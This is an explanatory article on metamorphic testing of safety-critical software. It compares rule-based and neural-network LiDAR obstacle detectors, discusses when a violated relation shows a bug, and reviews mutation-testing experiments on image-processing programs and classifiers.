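# Metamorphic testing of deep learning and conventional algorithms in safety-critical software

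## Test oracles, metamorphic relations and the two kinds of perception software

Metamorphic testing is a way to test software when nobody knows what the correct output should be. The tester runs a program on one input, changes the input in a planned way, runs the program again and compares the two outputs. If the program is correct, the outputs must satisfy a relation that the tester worked out beforehand. On two-way streets, for example, the shortest route from A to B must be as long as the shortest route from B to A. If a route planner returns 12 km one way and 14 km the other, the tester can tell that it is wrong without knowing the true distance.

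Metamorphic testing matters most for safety-critical software, whose failure can kill or injure people, such as programs that steer cars, land aircraft, move robots among people or guide medical treatment. Many of these programs depend on a perception system, which turns camera, LiDAR or other sensor data into a description of the surroundings. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, reviewed four fatal collisions involving autonomous vehicles and found a perception failure in each. In three of them, the system did not detect a truck, a trailer or a roadside crash barrier. In the fourth, its classifications of a pedestrian were so unstable that it ignored the pedestrian.

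### The oracle problem

Every test needs a test oracle, a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, gives this definition and traces the term to a 1978 work by William Howden. An oracle can come from a formal specification, an earlier version of the program, or a version that another team wrote independently. A crash is a crude oracle, since it is nearly always an error. If none of these works, a person has to judge the output.

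The output of perception software is hard to check. A LiDAR sensor fires laser pulses and times their reflections, and one sweep returns a point cloud of more than 100,000 three-dimensional points. The software reduces these to a short list of obstacles with positions and sizes. No person can read through the coordinates and confirm that the list is complete, and no specification defines which points belong to a pedestrian. If a second detector disagreed with the first, a tester would still not know which was right.

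People can still do the job slowly, by viewing each sweep on a screen and drawing a box around every object, but at ten sweeps a second, an hour of driving yields 36,000 point clouds. *LiRTest*, which presents a tool for testing LiDAR perception, calls manual collection and labelling prohibitively expensive. *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, by Liu, Kuo and colleagues, says the oracle problem occurs when no oracle exists or when using one costs too much. Perception is mostly the second case. After a decade of progress in driving software, *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) still lists the oracle problem as a major bottleneck.

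### Metamorphic relations

The sine function is a simple example. Suppose a program computes sines to 100 digits and a tester wants to check its answer for x = 1.234, but no table lists the value to that precision. Because sin(π − x) = sin(x) for every angle x, the tester can run the program on both 1.234 and π − 1.234 (about 1.907593) and check that the two results agree, allowing for rounding.

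Now suppose the programmer used only the first three terms of the series for sine, x − x³/6 + x⁵/120. The program returns about 0.9447 for 1.234 and about 0.9612 for 1.907593. These results differ by 0.0165, far more than rounding could explain, so the program is faulty. Both are wrong, since the true value is about 0.9438, but the tester can detect the fault without knowing that value.

The equation sin(π − x) = sin(x) is a metamorphic relation. To test a sine program with it, a tester can run the program on 1.234, the source test case, and on π − 1.234, the follow-up test case built from it. If the outputs break the relation, the pair of runs is a violation. *Metamorphic Testing*, a review of the field by Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), gives the general definition. Let f be the function that the program is meant to compute. A metamorphic relation is a necessary property of f, meaning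 one that follows logically from f, over two or more inputs x₁, …, xₙ and their outputs f(x₁), …, f(xₙ). To test a program P, the tester puts P in place of f in the relation, runs the source test cases, builds and runs the follow-up test cases, and checks whether the relation holds.

A metamorphic relation must involve two or more inputs, which excludes some useful checks. Checking that a computed sine lies between −1 and 1 involves only one input, so it is an ordinary assertion. Running two different programs on the same input and comparing the outputs does not count either.

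Passing the check is weaker evidence of correctness than failing it is of a fault. A program that returns 0.5 for every angle satisfies sin(π − x) = sin(x). Barr and colleagues call an oracle complete if it accepts all correct behaviour, and sound if everything it accepts is correct. A valid metamorphic relation is complete but almost never sound, which is why they class it as a partial oracle. Testers can catch more faults by using several relations at once. Adding sin(−x) = −sin(x) would catch the program that always returns 0.5.

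Metamorphic relations need not be equations or involve numbers. If a database query selects records that meet condition A or condition B, the same query without B must return a subset of the original records. The follow-up input can also depend on the source output. For example, if c is any stop on the shortest path that a program returns from a to b, the lengths of the shortest paths from a to c and from c to b must add up to the length of the original path. The tester cannot choose c until the program has returned that path.

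For a LiDAR detector, the metamorphic relations concern the scene. If the whole point cloud is rotated ten degrees about the vertical axis, the reported obstacles should rotate ten degrees too. *LiRTest* builds its follow-up test cases from similar geometric changes and from simulated weather. Another relation is an inclusion, in which adding stray points far from the road should not make an obstacle on the road disappear. This relation exposed missed obstacles in Baidu's Apollo driving software in 2018.

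### Where the method came from

Metamorphic testing began as a way to make use of tests that pass. Testers usually set these tests aside because they had revealed no error. In *Metamorphic Testing*, a technical report from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed assuming that the program still contained errors and using each passing test, with its output, to construct further tests.

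Its first example is a binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range where the number could be. In the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, a search for 25 correctly returns position 6, even though the code skips one element too many when it moves to the upper half of a range. The report's method is to search next for the neighbours of the number just found. Searches for 18 and 40 should return positions 5 and 7, but the faulty program reports that neither number is in the list.

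The report also recommended the method for programs already in use, whose outputs people seldom verify, and noted that it works without an oracle, an advantage that became its main attraction. The 2018 review by Chen and colleagues adds that the source test case does not have to pass, and that the method is also useful where an oracle exists, because it supplies new inputs that other strategies may miss.

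### Two ways to detect an obstacle

Perception software comes in two kinds, and obstacle detection from LiDAR data shows the difference well because both kinds can do the task.

A conventional algorithm follows rules that people wrote. *Lidar for Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes the classic sequence, in which ground filtering labels each point as ground or non-ground and clustering then groups the non-ground points into objects. The simplest form of clustering starts from one point, adds every point within a set distance, and repeats this for each added point until the group stops growing. *3D ToF LiDAR in Mobile Robotics* (2022) lists example settings of 0.75 m for the distance and 5 points for the smallest group. With these settings, the algorithm merges two pedestrians walking half a metre apart into one obstacle and reports no obstacle for an object that reflects only four points.

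Rules this explicit make it possible to prove when an algorithm will detect an obstacle. Bansal and colleagues analysed a published clustering algorithm and derived a condition of the form y ≥ ax + b, where y is the height of an obstacle, x its distance from the vehicle, and a and b are constants that depend on the sensor. If the condition and the assumptions behind the analysis hold, the algorithm detects the obstacle. To set a speed limit, an engineer can take the smallest obstacle that matters, say 10 cm high, solve for the greatest distance at which detection is certain, and choose a speed from which the car can stop within that distance.

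The rules have limits that tuning cannot remove. *LiDAR point-cloud processing based on projection methods* (2020) reports that a purely geometric pipeline kept up with the sensor's full 20 sweeps a second on a consumer laptop but could not measure the length of a car directly ahead, because the laser reaches only the car's rear.

A trained model gets its behaviour from data: people collect sweeps and draw the correct boxes on them, and an optimisation procedure adjusts a neural network's parameters until its output is close to those boxes. The default LiDAR detector in the open-source driving software Autoware is a network called CenterPoint. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes a base model that covers a square extending 76.8 m from the vehicle in each direction, divided into a 480 by 480 grid of cells 0.32 m wide. The network converts the points in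 each cell into a list of numbers, combines these across neighbouring cells, and outputs candidate boxes, each with a class and a score. The training data included about 28,000 LiDAR frames from the public nuScenes collection, according to *lidar centerpoint*, a copy of the detector's documentation.

This network has no hand-written rule for what a pedestrian looks like, so there is no 0.75 m threshold to inspect when it misses a pedestrian. Autoware stores the network's score for each box in a field named "existence probability" and discards boxes that score below 0.35. According to Autoware's *lidar centerpoint* page, however, the score is the network's classification confidence and not a probability, so a score of 0.35 does not mean a 35% chance that something is there.

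Working systems combine the two kinds. In Autoware 2.0.0, the default setup runs CenterPoint and conventional clustering side by side, and both send their detections to one tracking program, which follows objects from sweep to sweep. Clustering is included to detect objects that the trained detector handles badly. The tracker may start following an object from a cluster alone, though it is configured to ignore the cluster's size and orientation. An optional Autoware setup runs the two kinds in sequence. A trained network gives every point a class label, and a conventional program then groups the points of each class. Autoware's *label based euclidean cluster* page lists the distance tolerance and minimum cluster size for this grouping as settings.

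Other designs use the conventional algorithm as a guard. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an architecture, Perception Simplex, in which trained models drive while a provable LiDAR detector checks them. If the trained layer misses an obstacle that the detector reports, the car brakes to a full stop. The car can be overcautious because this is the only intervention available. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) puts a similar detector in the safety layer of an air taxi. It explains that software in that layer must be open to complete logical analysis, a requirement that deep learning did not yet meet.

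Testing such a system therefore usually means testing both kinds of software at once. A metamorphic relation between sweeps and obstacles applies to the whole processing chain, whichever kinds of software it contains.

### Example-based testing and structural coverage

Two older methods form the background against which metamorphic testing has to prove its worth, and they answer different questions.

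Example-based testing checks whether individual outputs are correct. The tester picks an input, writes down the expected answer, runs the program and compares the output with it. *Chapter 4* of SWEBOK, a standard guide to software engineering, defines testing in general similarly, as checking that a program provides expected behaviours on a finite set of test cases chosen from a usually infinite range. For a trained model, the examples form a labelled test set, and the result is normally a rate, such as the share of pedestrians that the detector found. Each verdict is only as reliable as the example's label, and the method cannot check outputs for unlabelled sweeps, which are nearly all of them.

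Structural coverage is the share of a program's internal parts, such as its statements, that a set of tests runs. When coverage is low, the tester can look next at the parts that have not run, since tests cannot reveal faults in statements they never run. In a typical neural network, nearly every statement runs on every input, so researchers use other measures, beginning with neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the tests activate above a threshold.

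Coverage does not measure whether a program's output is correct. In the faulty binary search from 1998, searching the same list for 25, 4 and 5 runs every statement, including the wrong one, and returns three correct answers: position 6, position 1 and "not in the list". Coverage is 100% and every test passes, but the program still cannot find 18. An example-based test that happened to include 18 would have caught the bug, whereas the metamorphic recipe selects 18 by rule because it is next to 25 in the list.

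## What a violated relation proves about conventional code and about a trained model

A violation shows that a program is wrong only if the relation is a necessary property of the function that the program should compute. *Datamorphic Testing* (2019) writes this as an implication: if a program P is correct on the inputs x₁, …, xₖ, then the relation holds between those inputs and the outputs P(x₁), …, P(xₖ). So if the relation fails, P is wrong on at least one of the inputs, though the tester cannot yet tell which. If the relation holds, P may still be wrong in a way that satisfies the relation, like the sine program that returns 0.5 for every angle.

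Many relations also hold only for inputs that meet a condition, which *Datamorphic Testing* calls the applicability condition. For the route planner in the previous section, the condition is that every street is two-way. A tester who uses a map with one-way streets will see violations even from a correct planner.

### A rule-based detector

A small conventional obstacle detector illustrates the argument. It is specified to first discard every point outside the road, a straight strip that extends 4 m to each side of the centre line. It then reports an obstacle wherever at least 5 of the remaining points are all within 0.5 m of one another.

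One relation is that if every point and both edges of the road move by the same distance in the same direction, the reported obstacles must move with them and otherwise stay the same. For points at positions p and q and a shift s, (p + s) − (q + s) = p − q, so the distances between points do not change. Each point also keeps its position relative to the edges of the road. The same points therefore survive the first step and form the same groups in the second.

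In another relation, the tester adds any number of points off the road. The first step removes them all, so the second step receives the original points and the output must be identical.

Now suppose a programmer avoids measuring the distance between every pair of points by dividing the ground into squares 0.5 m wide and counting the points in each. Five points lie in a line along the road, 10.40, 10.45, 10.48, 10.52 and 10.55 m ahead. They span only 15 cm, so the specification requires the program to report an obstacle. But one square ends at 10.50 m, so the program counts three points in that square and two in the next, and reports nothing. When the tester shifts the scene 0.20 m forward, all five points fall into one square and the program reports an obstacle. The violated shift relation exposes the bug, which in this case made the source output wrong.

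A different programmer forms the groups first and then discards every group that contains an off-road point. A pedestrian near the kerb reflects five points about 3.8 m from the centre line, and the program reports an obstacle. The tester adds a stray point at 4.1 m, just off the road. The program puts it in the same group as the other five, discards the whole group, and no longer reports an obstacle. The off-road relation catches this bug, and here the follow-up output is wrong. The shift relation misses it because the points and the edges move together.

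Both relations miss a simpler mistake, in which the programmer types 50 instead of 5 as the threshold. A pedestrian who reflects 20 points is then missing from the output before and after the shift, with or without extra off-road points. More tests of the same kind will not help, because neither proof uses the number 5 and so both relations hold for every threshold. An example-based test with five points close together and the expected answer "obstacle" catches the mistake.

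Tools that generate relations from existing code can make the same mistake. *GenMorph* (2023), which generates relations by an evolutionary search, notes that these relations reflect what the program does, which may differ from what it should do, so a person may have to check them. Such a tool could use the detector with the wrong threshold to produce the relation "removing one point from a group of 50 makes the obstacle disappear", which the faulty program satisfies and a correct one violates.

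### The same relations on a trained detector

Now suppose a neural network such as Autoware's CenterPoint replaces the two steps. The shift relation still describes the world correctly, since a pedestrian who moves with the scene is still a pedestrian. If the network detects the pedestrian before the shift but not after it, one of the two outputs is wrong. To this extent, the necessary-property argument also applies to the network.

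A violated relation in a trained model does not show that anyone made a mistake in the code, because every line may do what its programmer intended. A shift of 10 cm moves some points into neighbouring squares of CenterPoint's grid, which changes the network's input, and the score of a box might fall from 0.36 to 0.34, just below Autoware's cut-off. The squares were a bug in the hand-written detector, because its specification required it to measure distances, but they are part of the network's design.

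The off-road relation is weaker still. The network has no step that discards points off the road, and it combines each square with its neighbours, so points on the pavement can change the score of a pedestrian at the kerb. The relation does not follow from the network's design and has to be specified as a separate requirement.

The network can also have a fault similar to the wrong threshold. If the training data contained no wheelchair users, the network may miss them in every sweep, shifted or not, and still satisfy both relations. A reviewer could find the number 50 by reading the hand-written program, but could not find the network's fault the same way.

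### Where relations for trained models come from

Some relations follow from the mathematics of the code. Suppose a network summarises the points in each square by taking the largest value of each measurement. The largest of several numbers does not depend on their order, so shuffling the list of points must leave the output unchanged. If the output changes, the program has an error, such as reading only the first 20 points in each square. This relation holds for a network with random parameters as much as for a well-trained one, so it does not measure accuracy.

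Xie, Ho and colleagues (2010), in *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing*, worked out which relations are necessary for two classifiers in Weka, an open-source machine-learning package. One classifier, k-nearest neighbours, gives a new item the most common label among the k training items closest to it. It computes closeness from a sum of squared differences, one for each attribute. The order of the terms does not affect a sum, so reordering the attributes throughout the data must leave the label unchanged.

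Other relations seem just as safe but do not always hold. One is that if the classifier chooses label A, it should still choose A after the tester deletes every training item labelled B. Suppose k = 7, with three neighbours labelled A, two labelled B and two labelled C. When the B items are deleted, the next two nearest items replace them, and if both are labelled C, then C wins by four to three. The relation is certain to hold only if more than half of the k neighbours are initially labelled A. Xie and colleagues keep such relations, but only for validation, by which they mean checking whether the classifier behaves as its users would expect.

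Xie and colleagues found that Weka's naive Bayes classifier violated relations they had judged necessary, and they traced the violations to specific code. The program rounded attribute values coarsely. It also added one to the count of every label before computing proportions, so a label that never occurred in the training data still received a positive probability and was sometimes predicted. Xie and colleagues treat adding one as a defect, but it is a well-known statistical correction that Weka applied by default. It is a fault only if the intended function is the textbook formula rather than the corrected one, and testing cannot establish which was intended.

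*Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing* (Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) proved relations of this mathematical kind for support vector machines, another family of classifiers. Deep networks are harder to test this way because their training usually starts from random parameters, so two correct training runs give different results. Testers therefore have to compare sets of runs, as in statistical metamorphic testing.

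Other relations are requirements that people place on the finished model. *Model Testing beyond Accuracy*, a set of university lecture slides, gives their general form as f(g_I(x)) = g_O(f(x)), where f is the model, g_I changes the input and g_O changes the output to match. For the shift relation, g_I moves the points and g_O moves the boxes. Engineers impose this equation because a car needs to detect pedestrians wherever they stand, but training does not guarantee that it holds. A violation proves that the model fails the requirement, but does not show whether the cause is the code, the training data or the network design.

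Other relations hold only on average. Light rain should hardly change the share of pedestrians that a detector finds, though it may well hide one distant pedestrian. A single violation therefore doesn't prove that the detector is faulty, and the tester has to compare detection rates over many scenes. The slides call such expectations partial specifications that need not always hold.

The same wording can express different kinds of claims. "Shifting the scene shifts the detections" is a theorem about the hand-written detector. For the network, it can be a requirement an engineer sets or a tendency a tester measures.

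### Whether a violation is a bug

Researchers disagree about what to call a violation by a trained model. Some apply the same rule as for conventional code, that a program contains a fault if its inputs and outputs do not satisfy the relation. *MR-Scout* (2023), which presents a tool for extracting relations from existing test cases, states this rule for conventional code. *Scalability and Validation of Big Data Bioinformatics Software* likewise treats one violating pair as enough to conclude that a program has bugs. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) applies the rule to neural networks that search image collections. After an edit that preserves a query image's meaning, the top results should belong to the same category as the original query, and the paper counts any deviation as a fault.

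*Machine Learning in Production*, a textbook, takes the opposite view. It contrasts a trained model with a function that returns the next day's date. Even one wrong date is a bug, and being right for 99% of dates is not good enough, because a specification fixes the right output for every input. People use machine learning when they cannot write such a specification, for example to recognise cancer in an image. The book therefore says that a single wrong prediction is no reason to reject a model, advises against the term "model bug", and recommends judging whether the model is accurate enough for its purpose.

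*Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (2023) expresses the same view statistically, treating errors as tolerable as long as their proportion stays within a set limit. It adds two practical differences from ordinary bugs. A misclassified input usually has many similar inputs around it that reveal the same defect, and developers repair the defect by retraining the model on more data, often the failing test inputs.

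Dwarakanath and colleagues agree that a few wrong classifications do not amount to a bug, but they would check the code first, using relations that follow from its mathematics. A wrong output can come from poor training data, an unsuitable network design, training that arrived at the wrong function, or an error in the code. Developers, they say, almost always blame the data and collect more, which wastes effort if the code is at fault. A violation of the shift relation cannot show that the code is at fault, since any of the four causes could produce it.

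The tolerant view also has a moral drawback. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) observes that many experts would call misclassifications a feature of machine learning, and argues that presenting harmful errors as inevitable can make it harder to assign blame. Even when an error rate is accepted, people are still responsible for choosing the training data and the score below which the program discards a box.

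Much of the disagreement is about whether a requirement covers every input or sets an allowed failure rate. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, defines a machine-learning bug as any imperfection that causes a mismatch between the existing and the required conditions, whether it lies in the data, the learning program or the underlying framework. Under this definition, whether a violation reveals a bug depends on the requirement. If a 10 cm shift must never make a pedestrian disappear from the output, one violation shows that the detector fails the requirement, but if one disappearance in a thousand is allowed, a single violation in ten thousand tests is within the limit.

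The textbook is right that nobody can specify the whole task of recognising pedestrians, but a metamorphic relation specifies a small part of it and can be exact. However, a large network will probably break almost any strict requirement on some input, so disqualifying a network for any violation would leave none to use. This is one reason some testing tools count only the violations that could endanger someone.

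### False alarms and tolerances

Some violations come from a relation that is slightly wrong. Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues (2023), in *Bug or not Bug?*, tested a correct calculator program on 100 random pairs of digits. One of their relations was that multiplying both numbers by a constant greater than 1 should increase their sum. It held for 99% of the pairs and failed for 0 + 0. Requiring at least one number to be positive repairs the relation.

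Another relation is that adding the same constant to both numbers leaves the result unchanged. It holds for subtraction but failed on every addition. Duque-Torres and colleagues assume that a relation that always fails does not apply to the function, if the tester has first looked for an obvious fault. This is reasonable for a calculator but risky for a detector. A detector that swaps left and right in its output violates the relation for sideways shifts every time it reports an obstacle, so the tester might discard the relation and miss the bug.

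A transformation can also change the correct answer. Suppose a tester requires that deleting a tenth of the points at random leaves the detections unchanged. A rule-based detector that needs at least five points to report an obstacle should stop reporting a group of five when it loses one, so a correct program violates the relation. The tester can repair the relation by restricting it to groups that keep at least five points. A trained detector has no specified minimum number of points for a pedestrian, so the tester cannot repair the relation in the same way.

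A correct program can violate a relation even when the relation only adds information to the input. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) gives a relation that requires a program that detects patterns in medical images to still find every pattern it found in the original after the image is extended. But if the original cut off a shadow that the program detected, and the wider view shows that the shadow belongs to something harmless, the program would be right to stop reporting it.

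Unrealistic inputs are another source of false alarms. *AutoMT* (2025), which uses language models to generate driving tests, had people rate 118 follow-up test cases for realism. They rated 64.5% of the cases above neutral but agreed only moderately with each other, with a weighted Fleiss' kappa of 0.27 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). One complaint was that a scene looked blurred and unnaturally smooth, and another was that pedestrians rarely appear in such a place. Only the first is a good reason to dismiss a violation, since a car has to cope with pedestrians in unlikely places.

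A laser pulse normally stops at the first solid surface it hits, so a van parked beside a bend in the road hides whatever is behind it. If the tester adds the van's points to a point cloud without deleting the points behind it, the follow-up test case can contain the van and a pedestrian it should hide. No real sensor would return such a point cloud, but the error is easy to overlook.

Comparing outputs also requires a tolerance. For the sine program in the previous section, a tester can work out the tolerance from the rounding error. For a trained detector, someone has to choose it, because the reported boxes shift slightly whenever the input changes. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) tests detectors that combine LiDAR data from several vehicles. One of its relations requires that after the tester inserts an object, the detections equal the original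 detections plus that object. Strict equality can produce many false alarms, so the paper uses a looser criterion based on average precision, a standard score that reflects both how many reported objects are real and how many real objects the detector reports. Because the score covers many objects, it can stay within the tolerance even when the detector no longer detects one pedestrian.

Repeating a test does not remove false alarms. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) ran identical groups of inputs ten times. On average, 21% of the genuine violations recurred in all ten runs, and so did 23% of the false alarms. The paper tested software for text, but the same probably holds for perception software, because a faulty relation or method of comparing outputs is faulty in every run.

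### Limits from human perception

Someone still has to decide how much noise, rotation or rain a detector must withstand. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues propose that a perception component should withstand any change to an image that would not alter what a person perceives. Their requirements specify a transformation as a formula, a range for its parameters, and whether each output should stay the same or change to match. For example, if an object moves within an image, its box should move with it, but its class and the size of its box should stay the same. The detector should not lose or gain any objects.

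To find the range for random noise, the researchers added increasing amounts of it to a street photograph. At each step they estimated whether a person could see the difference, without human viewers, using an image-quality formula based on research into human vision. This put the limit at a noise variance of 0.067. The researchers then ran YOLO v4, a camera-based object detector, on the same photograph with a variance of 0.001, about one sixty-seventh of the limit. YOLO labelled a sign as a traffic light. It also detected a car that it had missed in the original photograph, so for that car the source output was wrong.

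Hu and colleagues conclude that using this version of YOLO in systems such as automated driving would be unsafe. One photograph is enough to show that the detector fails the requirement, but not how often it does so. The noise limit, a variance of 0.067, looks too generous. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, as is usual, that is a standard deviation of about 0.26, or a quarter of the range, and most people would notice noise that strong. The failure at 0.001 is stronger evidence, since the standard deviation there is only about 0.03.

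The proposal works best for changes that nobody can see, because an invisible change cannot alter a person's answer. For visible changes, Hu and colleagues say that each type needs its own justification, and they leave aside changes that they cannot write as a formula, such as different clothes on a pedestrian. They suggest using metamorphic testing to look for violations of the requirements. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) addresses the same theme for machine vision components. LiDAR has no comparable human standard, since people do not sense the world with laser pulses. The closest substitute would be to ask whether someone viewing the point cloud on a screen can still recognise the pedestrian.

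### Deriving relations and judging whether a set is enough

People find most relations by thinking about a program until a property occurs to them. In *NOETHER*, a theoretical paper, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to make this step more systematic. An expert describes the mathematical structures that a family of programs shares, such as symmetries and orderings, and an algorithm derives patterns for relations from them. For an obstacle detector, the symmetry of the ground under shifts would lead to the shift relation.

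The derivation is only as good as the description it starts from. If an expert declared that a driving scene stays the same when turned upside down, the resulting relation would follow from the description but be false of real roads. Li and colleagues say that writing the description remains an empirical, human step. They also disproved the stronger conjecture that the method would find every property expressible in the chosen structures. One counterexample comes from reactor physics, where the combined effect of separate banks of control rods is not the sum of their individual effects.

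The framework can also show in advance which faults a relation will miss. From the mathematics alone, Li and colleagues predicted that one family of relations would not detect a certain class of planted faults, and the prediction held within the scope they had set. Similarly, neither proof for the rule-based detector involves the threshold, so the relations could miss errors in it.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Complete MR Subsets under Semantic-Mutation Fault Models*, judge whether a set of relations is sufficient only against a chosen list of faults. They call a set complete if it catches every fault on the list that the tester has undertaken to catch. Their list is for scientific simulations and includes violations of conservation laws. Finding the smallest complete set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Repeatedly adding the relation that catches the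 most remaining faults produces a set at most 1 + ln q times the size of the smallest, where q is the number of faults to catch.

For the rule-based detector, the shift relation and the off-road relation form a complete set if the list contains only the bug with the squares and the bug with the discarded groups, but not if the tester also lists the threshold of 50.

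## Experiments with deliberately planted faults

A tool can also generate the faults. In mutation testing, the tool makes copies of a program, each with one small change, such as a minus sign replaced with a plus sign or a statement deleted. These copies are called mutants. *Provably Lossless Acceleration of DNN Mutation Testing via Memoization* (Ghanbari, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definitions. Tests kill a mutant if its output differs from the original program's. An equivalent mutant always behaves like the original, so no test can kill it. The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the number of mutants that are not equivalent.

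Mutation testing can also evaluate a metamorphic relation, as *Metamorphic Coverage* (2025) describes. A mutant is detected only if its outputs violate the relation, so a mutant with wrong outputs can survive.

Suppose a tool makes three mutants of the rule-based obstacle detector from the previous section, which reports an obstacle wherever at least 5 points lie within 0.5 m of one another. One mutant raises the threshold of 5 points, another lowers it, and the third adds the sideways positions of two points where it should subtract them. As before, the shift relation detects neither changed threshold, and whether it detects the wrong sign depends on the input and the size of the shift. For a pedestrian 3 m to the left of the vehicle, the third mutant computes distances of about 6 m between neighbouring points and reports nothing. It still reports nothing after a shift of 20 cm, so the relation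 holds. After a shift of 3 m to the right, the sideways positions are close to zero, the mutant reports the pedestrian, and the relation fails. The relation's score is one out of three with the large shift and zero with the small one.

Planted faults give the clearest measure of fault detection because the experimenter knows where each one is, and each mutant (a copy of the program with a planted fault) differs from the original only in that fault. An experimenter who plants 100 faults can count how many the tests miss, whereas a tester who finds 10 bugs in a real program cannot tell whether 2 or 200 remain.

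The mutation score does not count false alarms. An invalid relation that every program violates would detect every mutant, so the experimenter must first check that the original program satisfies each relation. Mutation tools also alter existing code, so they can hardly imitate a programmer who forgot a case. The score gives every mutant the same weight, whether it makes the program miss a pedestrian or slightly misplace one.

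There is good evidence that planted errors can stand in for real bugs in conventional programs. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) summarises evidence that test suites with higher mutation scores also detected more real faults across several Java projects, and that tests Google engineers generated to kill mutants detected real bugs in production systems. However, in *TensorMutation* (2026), Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski recall their earlier finding that even chains of several mutations fail to reproduce most real faults in conventional programs. Experiments on metamorphic relations tend to assume that mutants represent real faults. *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (2024) lists the choice of mutants as a threat to its results, but offers only the experimenters' belief that their mutants represent common faults.

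### Edge detection, dilation and erosion

In *Measuring Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations for Image Processing Using Mutation Testing*, Jafari and Nadeem (2024) planted faults in three short Python programs. Programs like these prepare images and clean up results in automated diagnosis from medical images.

The first program is a Sobel edge detector. It uses the 3 by 3 block around each pixel to compute the change in brightness from top to bottom, v, and from left to right, h. The edge strength is √(v² + h²). After computing all the strengths, the program divides each by the largest one. The other two programs move a small window over the image. Dilation replaces each pixel with the brightest one in the window, so bright regions grow, and erosion uses the darkest one, so bright regions shrink.

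The edge detector has four metamorphic relations. If the image is rotated by a quarter turn, transposed (rows and columns swapped), mirrored left to right or mirrored top to bottom, the edge map must change in the same way. A left-right mirror changes the sign of h, but squaring removes the sign. Transposition swaps v and h, which leaves the sum unchanged.

Jafari and Nadeem chose 95 brain MRI images of varying size, resolution, bit depth and type as source test cases. Together the images exercise every statement and branch, so no mutant survived merely because the tests skipped the changed code. After removing equivalent mutants by hand, the researchers had 162 for the edge detector. The tool had made 98 of these by replacing an arithmetic operator, 30 by replacing a comparison such as "less than", and 16 by deleting a statement. The other 18 came from six rarer kinds of change, such as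 making a loop run only once or in reverse.

Transposition detected 126 of the 162 mutants (77.8%), rotation 124 (76.5%), and each mirror relation 112 (69.1%). Most of the gap between transposition and the mirror relations comes from the arithmetic mutants, of which transposition detected 74 and each mirror relation 62. The algebra suggests why. If a mutant multiplies v by 4 instead of dividing it by 4, mirroring still changes only a sign, so both mirror relations hold. Transposition moves the excess weight from one direction to the other, which exposes the fault. None of the four relations detects a mutant that treats all directions alike. For example, if the program multiplies by the largest strength at the end instead of dividing by it, every pixel is wrong, but the error stays the same when the image is rotated or mirrored.

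For dilation and erosion, Jafari and Nadeem tested eight relations from earlier work and six of their own on 130 mutants, 95 of which had a changed arithmetic operator.

| Relation | Mutants detected (of 130) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mirroring left to right | 70 | 53.8% |
| Mirroring top to bottom | 68 | 52.3% |
| Dilation of an image corresponds to erosion of its negative | 60 | 46.2% |
| Eroding and then dilating does not restore the image, nor does the reverse | 67 | 51.5% |
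| Dilation does not shrink an object | 52 | 40.0% |
| Dilation does not increase the number of objects | 45 | 34.6% |
| Image and window can change places in dilation, but not in erosion | 68 | 52.3% |
| Shifting the window shifts the dilated image | 65 | 50.0% |
| New: rotation, for dilation | 58 | 44.6% |
| New: rotation, for erosion | 56 | 43.1% |
| New: transposition, for dilation | 58 | 44.6% |
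| New: transposition, for erosion | 64 | 49.2% |
| New: the order of two successive dilations does not matter | 62 | 47.7% |
| New: shifting the image shifts the eroded image | 67 | 51.5% |

Despite their middling rates, the new relations detected nine arithmetic faults that none of the eight older relations had found. The relation about shifting the eroded image detected all nine.

Two entries are suspect. The relation that eroding and then dilating an image does not restore it fails for a uniformly grey image, which a correct program returns unchanged. Jafari and Nadeem restrict their image-shifting relation to erosion because it did not hold for dilation in their tests. Mathematically, shifting an image also shifts its dilation, apart from effects at the border. The failure might come from the border or from a bug in the original dilation program, and they lost a chance to find out by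 dropping the relation.

The same relation can score very differently on another set of mutants. Jameel and Chao had earlier tested the eight older relations on 33 mutants, all with a changed comparison. The relation about an image and its negative detected 97% of those mutants but 46% of the later ones, while the left-right mirror relation went from 15% to 54%. Jafari and Nadeem present the higher figures as improvements, although the relations were the same and the mutants, test images and programming language were different. A detection rate therefore depends on the program, the inputs and the mutants as well as the relation.

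### A support vector machine and an image network

An early experiment by Dwarakanath and colleagues covers both a classical learning algorithm and a deep network. Their first program is an example application from the scikit-learn library that recognises handwritten digits in 8-by-8-pixel images. It uses a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between classes and scores each new image by its distance from that boundary.

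For two classes, training gives each training image xᵢ a weight αᵢ. The label yᵢ is +1 or −1. Training chooses the weights that minimise

½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ yᵢ yⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) − Σᵢ αᵢ

subject to Σᵢ yᵢ αᵢ = 0 and 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C, where C is a constant that the developer sets. The score of a new image x is

D(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b,

where b is another number from training. K, the kernel, measures how similar two images are. The linear kernel multiplies matching pixels and adds the products. The RBF kernel is exp(−γ‖a − b‖²), which shrinks as the distance between images a and b grows. The pixels enter training and scoring only through K, and all the proofs rest on this.

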